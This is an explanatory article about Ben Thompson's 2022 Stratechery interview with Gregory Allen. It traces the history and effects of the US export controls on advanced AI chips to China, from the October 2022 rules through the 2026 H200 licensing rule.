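# Ben Thompson's December 2022 Stratechery interview with Gregory C. Allen on the China chip ban

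## The interview, the two speakers and the history they discuss

On 15 December 2022, Ben Thompson published an interview with Gregory C. Allen about the "Past, Present, and Future of the ..." on Stratechery, his subscription site about the business of technology. "Chip ban" is Thompson's name for the US rules of 7 October 2022 that stopped most sales to China of advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. Allen, a former Pentagon official, worked at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, and had written a detailed early analysis of the rules.

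Subscribers received the interview as a transcript and a podcast. According to the summary on Stratechery's *ASML* topic page, the two men discuss the Biden administration's controls, the longer history of US-China relations, the history of Silicon Valley and the American military, and why chipmaking spread around the world. Only that summary is open to everyone, so an account of Allen's case has to rely on what he published elsewhere, chiefly *Choking Off China's Access to the Future of AI*, his October 2022 CSIS paper, which he also explained on a CSIS podcast of the same name.

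### Thompson and Allen

Thompson writes mostly about how companies make money and how their past choices limit what they can do next. In Acquired's *Stratechery (with Ben Thompson)* (2022), a podcast episode released ten days before the Allen interview, the hosts credited him with pioneering the subscription newsletter business and noted that Substack had pitched itself to its first investors as "Stratechery-in-a-box". He also lived in Taiwan for many years, which he discusses in Stratechery's *An Interview with Ben Thompson by John Collison*, and had been writing about the island's chip industry well before the ban.

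Allen had been director of strategy and policy at the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, the Pentagon office responsible for bringing AI into the armed forces, and had overseen the department's AI strategy. CSIS (2022) announced on 14 April 2022 that he was joining as director of its AI Governance Project, the post he held when he spoke to Thompson. Many biographies, including USCC's *Gregory Allen Bio* (2023), instead describe him as director of the institute's Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies, which did not yet exist at the time of the interview. CSIS (2023) announced the centre's founding on 3 April 2023, with $5 million from the software entrepreneur Romesh Wadhwani and with Allen in charge. Allen had left the Pentagon by April 2022, almost six months before the rules appeared, and he spoke about them as a well-informed outsider.

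Allen returned to Stratechery on 4 May 2023 to discuss China's response and the decision of Japan and the Netherlands to join the controls. He appeared again in March 2026 to discuss Anthropic and the American military, and Stratechery's *Higher Powers and Lower Macs* still introduced him as working at CSIS. CSIS has since appointed Aalok Mehta, who earlier worked on policy at Google and OpenAI, to lead the Wadhwani centre. Allen now runs Decision Tree Research, an independent firm that studies the geopolitics of strategic technologies, according to the speaker's note for SEMICON Taiwan's *Silicon Security in the New Era of AI*.

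### The rules of 7 October 2022

An export control is a rule that requires a government licence to send certain goods, software or know-how abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces US controls on commercial technology. On 7 October 2022 it issued 139 pages of new controls for China, which TIME (2022) described as a de facto ban on the chips that run AI. American companies designed more than 95 per cent of such chips in use in China. Suppliers would also need a licence for chipmaking equipment, and officials would refuse most applications, according to a New York Times report quoted in *US restricts GPU sales to China*. Plants in China run by American or allied companies could get a case-by-case review. The rules also limited the freedom of "U.S. persons" to support or service advanced chip plants in China, according to the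 International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE).

BIS could already restrict individual companies through the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may receive controlled American goods only under licence. Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, has been on it since 2019. The October rules applied to China as a whole. They also relied on the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American software or equipment. For example, if a Chinese firm designs an AI chip and orders it from a plant in Taiwan that uses American machines, Washington can demand a licence for the finished chip, even though no American company is party to the deal.

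Arguments about the ban constantly use two industry terms. A foundry is a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. The largest is TSMC in Taiwan, and China's leading one is SMIC. A process node is a generation of chipmaking technology, named in nanometres, with smaller numbers for more advanced generations. The numbers are only loosely comparable between companies; for example, Intel's 10-nanometre chips are close to TSMC's 7-nanometre ones. ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls and the Sullivan Tech Doctrine with Kevin Wolf* discussed the rules with a former BIS official within days of their release, and one of its opening questions was whether the rules would keep China from getting below 14 nanometres.

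### What Thompson had already written

Thompson first assessed the ban in a daily update that October, concluding that it made logical sense "even as it makes the status quo more fragile", in the words of Stratechery's *Chips* topic page. A second update covered the AI motive and how differently Beijing might interpret the same measures. When Thompson's podcast, Sharp Tech, covered the ban, Allen's paper was among the readings for the episode.

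Thompson's fullest treatment was Stratechery's *Chips and China*, published on 25 October. *Chips and China* spends some 3,500 words on Intel, TSMC and the Dutch machine maker ASML before it turns to China, because Thompson argues that China now has to repeat the industry's development. China would need its own TSMC, its own ASML, and replacements for ASML's suppliers, such as Zeiss, which makes the mirrors, and TRUMPF, which makes the lasers. It would also have to manage without the foreign partners who had shared the work among themselves. Thompson thought China would be helped by the knowledge that such machines can be built, the technology that foreigners had already shared, and a state willing to pay for production that no private firm would find economic. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu would now also have every reason to become demanding customers of Chinese chipmakers.

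Seven weeks before he published the interview with Allen, Thompson was uneasy about the ban and neither simply supported nor opposed it. In the short term, he had become noticeably more worried about a conflict over Taiwan. Over the medium term, he expected the ban to do real damage to Chinese AI. Over the long term, he warned, the United States might have given up an economic advantage that would otherwise have been permanent, because without a political reason no country would spend the money and decades needed to compete with TSMC or ASML when it could simply buy from them.

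On 27 October Thompson published an interview with Dan Wang, who followed Chinese technology for the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics and, according to Gavekal's *Dan Wang*, had been based in Hong Kong, Beijing and Shanghai for six years. They talked about the ban, that month's Communist Party congress and how Wang's view of China had changed. Wang saw the chip rules as one of several pressures on China. The transcript of a Bloomberg podcast with him from the same month opens with Covid lockdowns, the property slump and the effects of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, as well as the loss of chips. Allen added experience from inside the American defence department, which neither Thompson's business history nor Wang's reporting from China could offer.

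### Silicon Valley's first customer

Engineers at Texas Instruments and Fairchild Semiconductor invented the integrated circuit, which puts several electronic components on one piece of semiconductor, in 1958 and 1959. Hardly any buyers could afford one except the armed forces and the space programme. They had good reason to pay, since a missile has little room for bulky electronics and nobody can repair it in flight. In 1962 the designers of the Apollo guidance computer chose Fairchild's chips, and Texas Instruments won the work for the Minuteman II nuclear missile.

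In a 1971 study for the Brookings Institution, the economist John Tilton traced how quickly this dependence on the state declined. Defence accounted for all of American production of integrated circuits in 1962, 72 per cent in 1965 and 37 per cent in 1968. Over the same six years, the average price fell from $50 to $2.33.

The economics that Thompson sets out in *Chips and China* explains why the two movements belong together. A chip factory, or fab, is enormously expensive to build, but each additional chip costs very little to make. The company that sells the most chips can therefore charge the least for each and still pay for its next factory. Military orders sustained the industry while volumes were small and prices high, but after that no defence ministry could match the volume of the civilian market. Intel's first microprocessor, released in 1971, began as an order from Busicom, a Japanese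 calculator maker.

The Soviet Union also had a large military demand for electronics. Lux Capital's *There's always been a global race to develop chip technology*, a podcast with the historian Chris Miller, whose book *Chip War* appeared days before the ban, traces the Soviet industry's struggles to its lack of a consumer market and emphasizes the importance of the pocket calculator in the West. Military money, then, was enough to start a chip industry but not to keep it at the forefront. Consumer electronics have since reached a scale that the engineers of 1962 could not have planned for. Miller says in WWSG's *The Most Amazing — and Dangerous — Technology in the World*, the transcript of a conversation with the journalist Ezra Klein, that the main chip of a new iPhone holds around 15 billion transistors.

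### Why the factories moved to Asia

As chip prices fell, wages mattered more. Workers had to attach tiny wires to early chips and seal each one in its package by hand, but they could do this far from the fab. Fairchild opened an assembly plant in Hong Kong in 1963, and Texas Instruments opened one in Taiwan at the end of the decade. Making the silicon itself was harder and stayed in the United States for the time being.

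That changed with the foundry. Morris Chang, a veteran of Texas Instruments, drew up the plan for TSMC in 1987 at the request of the Taiwanese government. In a later explanation quoted by Stratechery, he said Taiwan was weak in research, chip design, sales and intellectual property but had some promise in manufacturing, so he proposed a company that would only manufacture. Such a company had no customers, because every chip firm of the time ran its own fabs. But Chang had seen designers give up on leaving their employers because they lacked the money to build a factory, and he guessed that they would become his market. Nvidia started in 1993 with $20 million and has never owned a fab. Qualcomm gave up manufacturing in 2001, Apple began to design its own chips about a decade later, and AMD abandoned its fabs in 2009.

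TSMC became a leading chipmaker partly through its partnership with ASML, which makes lithography machines, the tools that use light to draw a chip's pattern on a silicon wafer. The big American chipmakers bought from Nikon and Canon and had little interest in a Dutch newcomer, but TSMC was interested, and the two companies worked together through successive changes in technology. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung all paid to help ASML finish a machine that used extreme ultraviolet light. Intel put in $4.1 billion, about three times as much as TSMC, but then decided to use its existing equipment for another generation or two. TSMC used the new machines for the critical layers of its 5-nanometre chips in 2020. By then Intel had spent years failing to ship its 10-nanometre chips, and by 2022 it was a customer for TSMC's newest process.

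Cheap labour explains the location of the 1960s assembly plants much better than that of today's cutting-edge fabs. In Noahpinion's *Chris Miller, historian and author of "Chip War"*, Miller says tools make up about 70 per cent of the cost of a cutting-edge fab and cost the same everywhere, and he regards the difference in engineers' pay as minor. He gives more weight to the tax treatment of these huge investments, the price and speed of construction, and the practical knowledge that Taiwanese and Korean firms have maintained by continually building fabs. Much of this depends on government policy, which other governments could in principle copy.

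Asian firms did not win in every part of the chip business. Japanese companies seemed about to take it over in the late 1980s, but Miller argues that they chased market share at the expense of profit and neglected software. American firms moved to products that software protected from direct competition. Intel's tie to Windows protected it, and CUDA, the programming interface that AI developers learned to use, later protected Nvidia.

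### What this left in American hands

A chokepoint is a step in the supply chain dominated by a few firms or countries, which can deny everyone else access to it. By 2022 the United States held several. It designed nearly all the AI chips that China used, it led in chip-design software, and two of its companies, Applied Materials and Lam Research, made machines that advanced fabs needed. Thompson explains this by comparative advantage. China had specialised in labour-intensive work and richer countries in precision machinery, which China bought from abroad, and an "infinite number of decisions on the margins" added up to a power that nobody had set out to create. In a 2024 interview carried by WUOT, a public radio station, Allen said that designing a substitute for Nvidia's chips would not be enough, because China would also have to replace TSMC, ASML and Applied Materials, whose machines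 he compared in difficulty to the James Webb Space Telescope.

Two of those four companies are foreign, since ASML is Dutch and TSMC is Taiwanese. Tokyo Electron, another important toolmaker, is Japanese. The foreign direct product rule lets Washington restrict some of what these companies sell, but denying China the whole supply chain also requires their governments' cooperation.

The United States itself depended on Taiwan for both older chips and the newest ones. In *Chips and China*, Thompson estimated that Intel was only three to five years behind TSMC at the leading edge, but he thought the older, simpler chips used in cars and household goods would be harder to replace. TSMC keeps its old fabs running for decades, long after they have paid for themselves, and one built in 1990 was still running in 2022. Intel had sold or reused its old equipment. As a result, the United States made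 9 per cent of the world's chips at nodes above 45 nanometres in 2019, and 6 per cent of those between 28 and 45. China's shares were 23 and 19 per cent, and Taiwan's were the largest in both groups.

TSMC was building a fab in Arizona when Thompson and Allen spoke, but Thompson had found the reality "a bit more grim" than the excitement around it. The company planned to keep production there one generation behind its plants in Taiwan. In Stratechery's 2026 article *TSMC Risk*, he still described AI as physically dependent on Taiwan.

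## Why Allen thought the United States acted

American companies' hold on several chokepoints gave Washington the means to cut China off. Allen explained why it decided to do so in his October 2022 CSIS paper. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The American and Chinese governments both expect AI to shape military power.
2. Large AI systems need advanced chips.
3. Almost all such chips in China are American designs.
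4. China has a policy of military-civil fusion, which means making commercial technology available to its armed forces. In practice, nobody can supply Chinese companies without also supplying the army.
5. Therefore only a ban on sales to the whole country can enforce a rule against military use.

The US government had always been willing to deny technology to the Chinese military but much more reluctant to deny it to Chinese business. Allen thought the Biden administration had given up trying to cut off the military without also cutting off business. Under the new rules, even an American company could not buy the best AI chips for a data centre in China.

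### The Xeon ban of 2015

Allen's main example of a narrower rule that failed involves the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), a Chinese military university that builds supercomputers. Its Tianhe-2 had led the world ranking since June 2013 and ran on more than 80,000 Intel Xeon server processors, according to eWeek's *U.S. Blocks Intel From Supplying Chips for Chinese Supercomputers*. The Commerce Department told Intel it needed a licence to keep supplying Xeons for Tianhe-2 and the older Tianhe-1A, then rejected its application. In February 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2015) added NUDT to the Entity List because it believed the two machines were being used in work on nuclear explosives.

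That April, The Register (2015) doubted that the ban would achieve much, since a shell company could buy high-end Xeons on the open market and ship them to China. According to Allen, direct sales to the military ended, shell companies took over the buying, and NUDT built new supercomputers with the latest Xeons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) confirmed part of this account, reporting that NUDT had kept buying under another name, using four addresses missing from the list. The claim that its later machines contained banned Xeons rests on Allen's paper.

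China's nuclear weapons laboratory has been on the blacklist since 1997, but it too obtained American chips. *Chinese Nuclear Lab Uses Intel, Nvidia Chips Despite Ban*, from Tom's Hardware, summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation of the laboratory's research papers, which described computers with Xeon processors and Nvidia GeForce graphics cards. Former officials told Allen that the Chinese or Russian military can sometimes set up a shell company in days, while American investigators may need years to uncover it.

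These cases are good evidence that blacklisted buyers can still get hardware. They are weaker evidence of military-civil fusion, because a military university that buys under a false name doesn't need help from a commercial partner. The new ban on AI chips would not have covered most of this hardware either, because it applies only above a performance threshold, and ordinary server processors and gaming cards fall below it. For those, the October rules relied on a separate licence requirement for goods destined for a Chinese supercomputer, which a seller can comply with only if it knows where the goods are going.

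A ban on the whole country does make a difference for the most powerful AI chips, since a shell company can no longer buy them legally inside China and someone has to smuggle them in. How many Nvidia chips have reached China that way was still a question for senators on 3 December 2026, when they put it to the company's chief executive, as McGuire (2026) describes in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*

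### Military-civil fusion

Phytium, a Chinese chip designer, is a better example of military-civil fusion. It worked with a Chinese military research centre on supercomputing for hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. According to an article carried by the University of Colorado Boulder (2021), the trade behind this work was legal and hard to regulate, because the same chips can run a commercial data centre or a military supercomputer. The Biden administration blacklisted Phytium and six other Chinese organisations in April 2021.

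Allen gave an older precedent in a 2022 Time article, *The Only Way the U.S. Can Win the Tech War with China*. In 1946 Britain sold the Soviet Union 25 Rolls-Royce Nene jet engines, with a licence to make more, after the Soviets promised to use them only in civilian aircraft. Soviet engineers copied the engine and designed the MiG-15 fighter around it, and American pilots fought against MiG-15s in Korea. Allen told the story to argue that allies must act together, but it also explains why he trusted promises of civilian use so little.

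Officials made much the same argument about military-civil fusion. The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), notes that earlier limits on Americans' help to foreign weapons programmes generally applied only when the Americans knew what their work was for. Fusion made this harder to know, so the bureau now required a licence for support to advanced chip production even when nobody could establish the final use. Kevin Wolf, the former bureau official whom ChinaTalk interviewed that month, also thought that a rule aimed at a state policy had to cover the whole country.

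How much the army gains from Chinese companies' success is harder to establish. In Schneider and Zhang's *China + AI = Military Advantage?* (2023), an interview published a month after Thompson's, Allen said that a huge collection of Chinese faces doesn't necessarily help anyone build a missile guidance system. He thought the army benefits largely because successful AI companies encourage universities to train more engineers, which gives the armed forces a larger workforce to draw on. This is plausible, but the connection is much looser than when a company passes a chip to the army, and the same could be said of almost any successful high-technology industry.

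### How much an army needs data-centre chips

Allen's premise about expectations is the easiest to support. *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, his testimony to a congressional commission on China, cites Beijing's 2017 AI plan and its 2019 defence white paper, in which Beijing said it expected "intelligentized" warfare soon. Allen also described a 2018 speech he had attended by Zeng Yi, an executive at the state arms maker NORINCO, who predicted that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025. Zeng's talk was later removed from the published transcript. But Allen warned that there is little public evidence of what the Chinese military has adopted, and that military journals may exaggerate.

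A military could expect AI to matter in war without needing the chips that the United States banned. Its clearest need for them is in simulation. Engineers use supercomputers to model nuclear explosions and the flight of hypersonic missiles, and BIS named both uses in the rule. The United States does similar work. According to The Dispatch, Pentagon officials said in June 2025 that they had used supercomputing to develop the "bunker buster" bombs dropped on Iranian nuclear sites.

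The connection is indirect for AI inside a weapon. In CSIS's *China's Approach to Artificial Intelligence*, Allen explains that some stages of AI work need far more computing than others. Developers may train a model on many chips in a data centre, then run a compact version on a small chip in a drone. The Blowfish A2, a Chinese drone whose maker advertises autonomous strikes, weighs 38 kilograms and is too small to carry a server rack. The October rules did not restrict chips for individual computers, so they could slow the training of such a weapon's software without cutting off the chips needed to run it.

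Training also takes data, which may be the scarcer resource. Allen told the commission that images labelled for satellite reconnaissance are of little use for a missile's guidance computer, and that a country at peace has few chances to record enemy forces up close. China might have no data advantage in missile targeting or drone navigation, and more chips would not make up for the missing data. But his point applies best to narrow systems for recognising targets. A general language model can help with planning, software and intelligence reports without a special military data set, and training one takes a lot of computing. The military case for restricting data-centre chips has therefore become stronger since Allen first made it.

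Chinese executives confirm that the chips matter for large models. Allen quoted Liang Wenfeng, the head of the AI company DeepSeek, in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 2 December 2025. Liang had said that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money, and estimated that Chinese companies had to use two to four times as much computing power to get the same results. Allen thought that without the ban, the first cluster of a million AI chips might well have been built in China. This evidence concerns commercial AI, so it supports the military argument only if the army can use what the companies make.

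### American chips in Chinese hands

China depended on American chip designs in 2022, chiefly Nvidia's, partly because the first Trump administration had cut Huawei off from TSMC. Allen told the Senate that before the cutoff, in mid-2019, Huawei launched an AI chip made on TSMC's 7-nanometre process, and that Nvidia did not sell a 7-nanometre AI chip until 2020.

There is now more evidence about military use than when Allen wrote, though much of it comes from people who want stricter controls. The nuclear laboratory's GeForce cards show that a weapons institute used Nvidia products, but those were gaming cards. In *China wants an AI-powered military built with Nvidia chips*, an article for The Hill, Bresnick and McFaul (2025) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology cited new evidence that the Chinese military was actively buying and using American semiconductors.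 In February 2026 Lieutenant General Joshua Rudd, Donald Trump's nominee to lead the National Security Agency, told Congress that China was seeking advanced chips to speed up its work on AI-enhanced weapons (Chalfant 2026, *NSA pick warns of China pursuing AI chips for weapons*).

The most specific allegation is that Nvidia gave DeepSeek extensive technical help with models that the Chinese military later used. *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (Nellis, 2026) reports that John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, made the allegation in a January 2026 letter to the commerce secretary, based on documents that the committee had obtained from Nvidia. If he is right, this is the route that Allen described, from an American chip through a Chinese company to the military. But DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download,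 so the Chinese military, or a foreign one, could have used them without any policy of military-civil fusion. The allegation also doesn't establish how useful the models were or how many American chips the Chinese military has of its own.

### From a moving limit to a fixed one

For years the United States had tried to stay about two generations of chip technology ahead of China. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, publicly dropped this aim three weeks before the ban, in a speech on 16 September published as *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022). He said that the old "sliding scale" no longer suited the times and that the United States now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

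Allen wrote that the administration intended to hold its performance threshold constant, so that the gap between the chips China could buy and the best chips would grow. If the best chip doubles in performance with each generation, a limit fixed at the level of today's best chip would leave China with half of the best performance after one generation, an eighth after three and a thirty-second after five. If China could instead buy chips that were two generations old, it would always have a quarter of the best performance, and its chips would improve as fast as everyone else's.

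Sullivan did not mention a fixed threshold. He said export controls could wear down an adversary's forces over time, and cited Russia as an example, which was using chips from dishwashers in its military equipment. The example is awkward for the ban because it suggests that an army can keep some of its weapons working with ordinary chips.

Allen described the policy in much stronger terms than officials did. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the press release for the rules, cites weapons of mass destruction, faster military decisions, autonomous military systems and human rights abuses. Alan Estevez, the official in charge of export controls, said his aim was to keep sensitive technology from China's "military, intelligence, and security services". Allen described a policy of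 "strangling with an intent to kill" large parts of the Chinese technology industry, and of pushing its chipmaking below the level it had already reached. He inferred this from how the rules fitted together. In his own words, not an official's, he also imagined Washington saying that military-civil fusion had left it no choice but to end all sales.

### Was the real target China's economy?

Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, asked Wolf whether America simply wanted a long-term economic edge. Wolf thought nothing in the rule suggested a purely economic aim, although he accepted that the overwhelming majority of uses for the restricted goods were commercial. The Chinese government has never accepted the military explanation. The Washington Times (2025) quoted Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesman, accusing the United States of "malicious attempts to blockade and keep down China".

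In 2022, Allen contrasted the ban with that year's controls on Russia. He wrote that those controls were meant to cause a recession and inflation, while the measures against China hit a limited set of targets. Yet in Time he noted that AI was the first technology priority in China's five-year economic plan, and that the United States intended to stop China from achieving it. Sullivan had described leadership in computing, biotechnology and clean energy as a national security imperative, and computing as a source of economic growth. That definition of national security is broad enough to include economic strength. The military motive looks genuine, but the policy works by holding back a commercial industry, and American officials knew that when they chose it.

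By December 2025 Allen himself was putting more weight on the economic contest. His Senate testimony is mostly about which country leads in AI and has little on weapons. In it he responded to critics of the controls who argued that American companies could spend their Chinese revenue on research and that bans encourage China to invest in competitors. He replied that both objections assume Chinese policy depends mainly on what the United States does. China came to dominate solar cells and made rapid gains in electric cars even though the United States had not restricted exports in either industry.

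He then asked the senators to imagine that the United States sold China nuclear submarines. The critics' reasoning implied that the sales would pay for American research and weaken China's will to build its own. Allen thought China would obviously buy them, take them apart and go on supporting its own shipyards. The comparison is effective against the idea that selling to China would be enough to keep it dependent. It is much weaker as an argument for the whole ban, because nuclear submarines have no civilian customers and the critics dispute whether AI chips belong in the same category.

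Thompson feared that the ban would give China a political reason to compete where it would otherwise have been content to buy. Allen agreed that American controls had strengthened China's desire for self-reliance, but he dated the change to April 2018, when Washington cut off the telecoms company ZTE. If Allen is right, China had that reason more than four years before the ban, and lifting the ban would not remove it.

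## Stopping the sale of AI chips to China

In his October 2022 CSIS paper, Allen described the ban as four "chokeholds": on AI chips, chip design software, chipmaking equipment and the components inside that equipment. The restrictions on chips came first. News broke at the start of September 2022 that the Commerce Department had written to Nvidia and its American rival AMD, restricting sales of their best AI chips to China. The October rules replaced those letters with a general limit for chips from any company, including future competitors abroad. A seller could still apply for a licence to sell chips above the limit, but officials would start from a "presumption of denial".

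### The two limits

A chip needed a licence if it exceeded limits on both computing power and interconnect speed, which is how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. The interconnect limit was 600 gigabytes per second, counting traffic in both directions but excluding traffic to the chip's own working memory. Developers train a large AI model by dividing the calculation among thousands of chips that constantly swap results, while a chip in a games console works more or less alone. According to Allen, the White House added the second limit so that China could still buy powerful chips for individual computers.

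Allen gives the computing limit as 300 trillion operations per second. The Bureau of Industry and Security used a slightly different measure. Its rule multiplies the number of operations, in trillions per second, by the length in bits of the numbers the chip is working on, and sets the limit at 4,800. The bit length matters because a chip can usually handle about twice as many 8-bit numbers as 16-bit numbers in the same time, so a simple count of operations would depend on which kind the manufacturer chose to advertise. The two versions of the limit agree for 16-bit numbers, the usual choice for training at the time:

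- 300 trillion operations × 16 bits = 4,800
- 600 trillion operations × 8 bits = 4,800

If a chip could work with several bit lengths, the bureau used the highest result. It relied on the manufacturer's claims for these figures but ignored the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros in the data.

### The A100 and the A800

Nvidia rated the A100, its main data-centre chip since 2020, at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That gives a score of 4,992, 4 per cent above the limit. Its interconnect speed was exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The bureau had evidently based both limits on this chip, and Allen later said that they matched the state of the art in early 2020.

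Within weeks Nvidia was selling the A800 in China. It had the same computing power as the A100, but Nvidia had cut the interconnect speed to 400 gigabytes per second. A chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so the A800 didn't need one. Nvidia then did the same with its next generation, selling the H800 in place of the H100. The table uses Nvidia's ratings for the versions that go into large servers.

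| Chip | Computing score | Interconnect (GB per second) | Sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Licence needed from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | Free until October 2023 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Licence needed from October 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | Free until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | Free until April 2025 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Case-by-case review since January 2026 |
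| B200 | about 36,000 | 1,800 | Licence normally refused |

The slower connection did not delay a buyer's work much. Suppose a group of A100s spends 80 seconds calculating and 20 seconds exchanging data. On A800s the exchange takes 30 seconds, so the job takes 110 seconds instead of 100. Programmers can recover some of the lost time by having the chips exchange one batch of results while they calculate the next. The cut also affected only the fast links inside a server, since chips in different servers communicate over a separate and much slower network. In a December 2023 interview with The Wire China, Allen said that the limit did not seem to have been an especially large burden on Chinese developers.

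Allen's Senate testimony two years later, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, implies a much larger penalty. He took Liang Wenfeng's "two to four times" estimate to be the effect of using H800s instead of H100s. But in the original interview, Liang was talking about less efficient model designs, training methods and use of data. A slower link between chips could hardly quadruple the cost of training by itself.

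DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model is a better guide. The company trained V3 on 2,048 H800s in less than two months. Its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip, about 15 per cent, to manage communication, and limited how many servers each piece of data could travel to. They would have needed some of this on H100s too. Using the H800 mostly meant that DeepSeek lost some computing power and had to do a good deal of skilled work.

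### Why Chinese buyers stayed with Nvidia

Chinese companies had another reason to accept a slower Nvidia chip. AI developers write much of their software with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, which makes it easier to divide a calculation into many parts that run at once. It also lets old programs run on new chips and new programs on old ones. A customer who leaves Nvidia has to solve many software problems that CUDA already solves for free. Allen thought this largely explained why Nvidia had 95 per cent of AI chip sales in China, an estimate he took from Fubon, a Taiwanese financial group.

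The first objection to the ban also concerned CUDA. Critics of the September letters argued that Chinese chip designers had failed because they could not win customers from Nvidia, and that Washington was now giving them those customers. With enough money and users, the critics said, the designers might build a rival to CUDA and sell it around the world. Allen agreed that a ban on chip sales alone would have made little sense, but he thought the other three chokeholds were there to stop Chinese designers from using the opportunity.

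The A800 and H800 postponed the problem by keeping Chinese developers on CUDA, but they also weakened the ban. By October 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was saying that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 per cent to zero. That figure refers to official sales, and Chinese companies were still using the Nvidia chips they already had.

### The October 2023 update

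On 17 October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the interconnect limit, so a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to put a chip under the ban. The ban therefore covered the A800 and the H800. The bureau also simplified the calculation, after companies had complained that only a small group of specialists could understand the original rules.

The new rules replaced interconnect speed with performance density, which is the computing score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Without a density test, a company could have split one banned chip into several smaller ones, each scoring below 4,800, for the buyer to reconnect. The rules therefore banned chips that scored at least 1,600 if their density was 5.92 or more, just below the A100's density of about 6.

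Chips somewhat weaker than those banned fell into what Allen called a "gray zone." A company that wanted to sell one to China had to notify the bureau and wait up to 25 days for an answer. Doug O'Laughlin, a chip analyst, told ChinaTalk that the measures were "pretty draconian" and that Nvidia had no meaningful way around them. Within weeks Nvidia was preparing the H20. It scored 2,368, and Nvidia had aimed it just below the gray zone, which began at 2,400 for most large chips. Allen mistakenly assumed that the H20 fell within the zone, where officials could still stop it.

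The update also dealt with a gap Allen had pointed out a year earlier. The 2022 rules did not cover a Chinese company's data centre abroad, such as in India. The new rules took account of where a buyer or its parent company had its headquarters, and extended the licence requirement to many more countries through which chips might travel.

On 26 October 2023, Thompson interviewed Allen about the update. According to Stratechery's summary, they discussed how Washington's thinking had changed over the year, "both because of China's response and because of AI". That December, Allen suggested two explanations for the update to The Wire China. Officials might always have wanted to keep China out of the boom in large language models but drawn their first limits badly. Or they might have thought they had years to spare, then changed their minds when OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after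 the original ban.

### Did fixed limits leave China further behind?

Allen had named his paper after China's access to the *future* of AI because he expected a fixed limit to hurt China more each year. For hardware on legal sale, his forecast was right for about three years. The H100 scored more than three times the limit, and the B200, which Nvidia announced in 2024, scored seven and a half times the limit. Once the A800 and H800 were gone, the H20 was the best Nvidia chip that China could freely buy, and the B200's computing score was 15 times the H20's.

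Chinese models did not fall behind nearly that fast. In January 2025, about four months after OpenAI first showed o1 to the public, DeepSeek released R1, which matched o1 on many math and programming tests. In July 2025 another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K2, which it trained on H800s. In late 2026 the best Chinese models are still some months behind the best American ones.

One reason is that the ban limits each chip's performance, not the number of chips. A company can make up for weak chips by buying more of them, if it can pay for the electricity and get them to work together. Chips also stay useful for longer than the forecast seems to assume. Allen told the Senate that Google was still using all its eight-year-old AI chips. Chinese companies also had time to stock up. Tencent said in late 2023 that it had enough A800s and H800s for several years. DeepSeek's V3 and R1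 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 are therefore better evidence about the gap in the first year of the ban than about the stricter rules that followed.

Executives in China still describe chips as their main constraint. Wang Qi, a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, said in May 2025 that the shortage of graphics cards and computing resources was its "most severe problem", and that tighter American controls would widen the gap with the United States in the use of AI. A company short of chips can train a good model but be unable to serve it to hundreds of millions of people, or to run as many experiments as its American competitors. Thompson expected real damage to Chinese AI over the medium term. There has been some, but it is more evident in the cost and scale of Chinese AI than in the quality of its best models.

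### From the H20 to the H200

The H20 had about 15 per cent of the H100's computing power, so it was poor for training. But it could read data from its memory faster than the H100 could. Memory speed matters when a model is answering questions, because the chip has to read much of the model again for each new word. The rules of 2022 and 2023 set no limit on memory speed, so a chip could be weak by their measure and still be very good at running finished models.

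In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The administration reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15 per cent of its revenue from those sales. By then the Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the chip. On 8 December 2025, six days after Allen's testimony, Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, in return for 25 per cent of the proceeds. The H200 has more than six times the computing power of the H20.

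The policy took legal form in a rule in the Federal Register (2026) of 15 January. Officials now judge applications case by case if a chip scores below 21,000 and its memory speed is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The exporter has to meet several conditions:

- Sales to China must not delay orders from American customers or take up factory capacity that those customers need.
- China may receive no more than half as many units of the chip as American customers have received.
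- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples before each shipment leaves.
- The buyer must check who uses the chips, including anyone who uses them over the internet.

The presumption of denial remains for more powerful chips such as the B200, for chips sent to China from third countries, and for Chinese companies' operations abroad.

The new ceiling is more than four times the limit Allen had expected Washington to hold constant. It lets China buy good chips from the previous generation but not the newest ones, which is close to the "sliding scale" that Jake Sullivan publicly abandoned in 2022. If officials raise the ceiling again as chips improve, the gap between the chips China can buy and the newest ones will no longer widen as Allen described.

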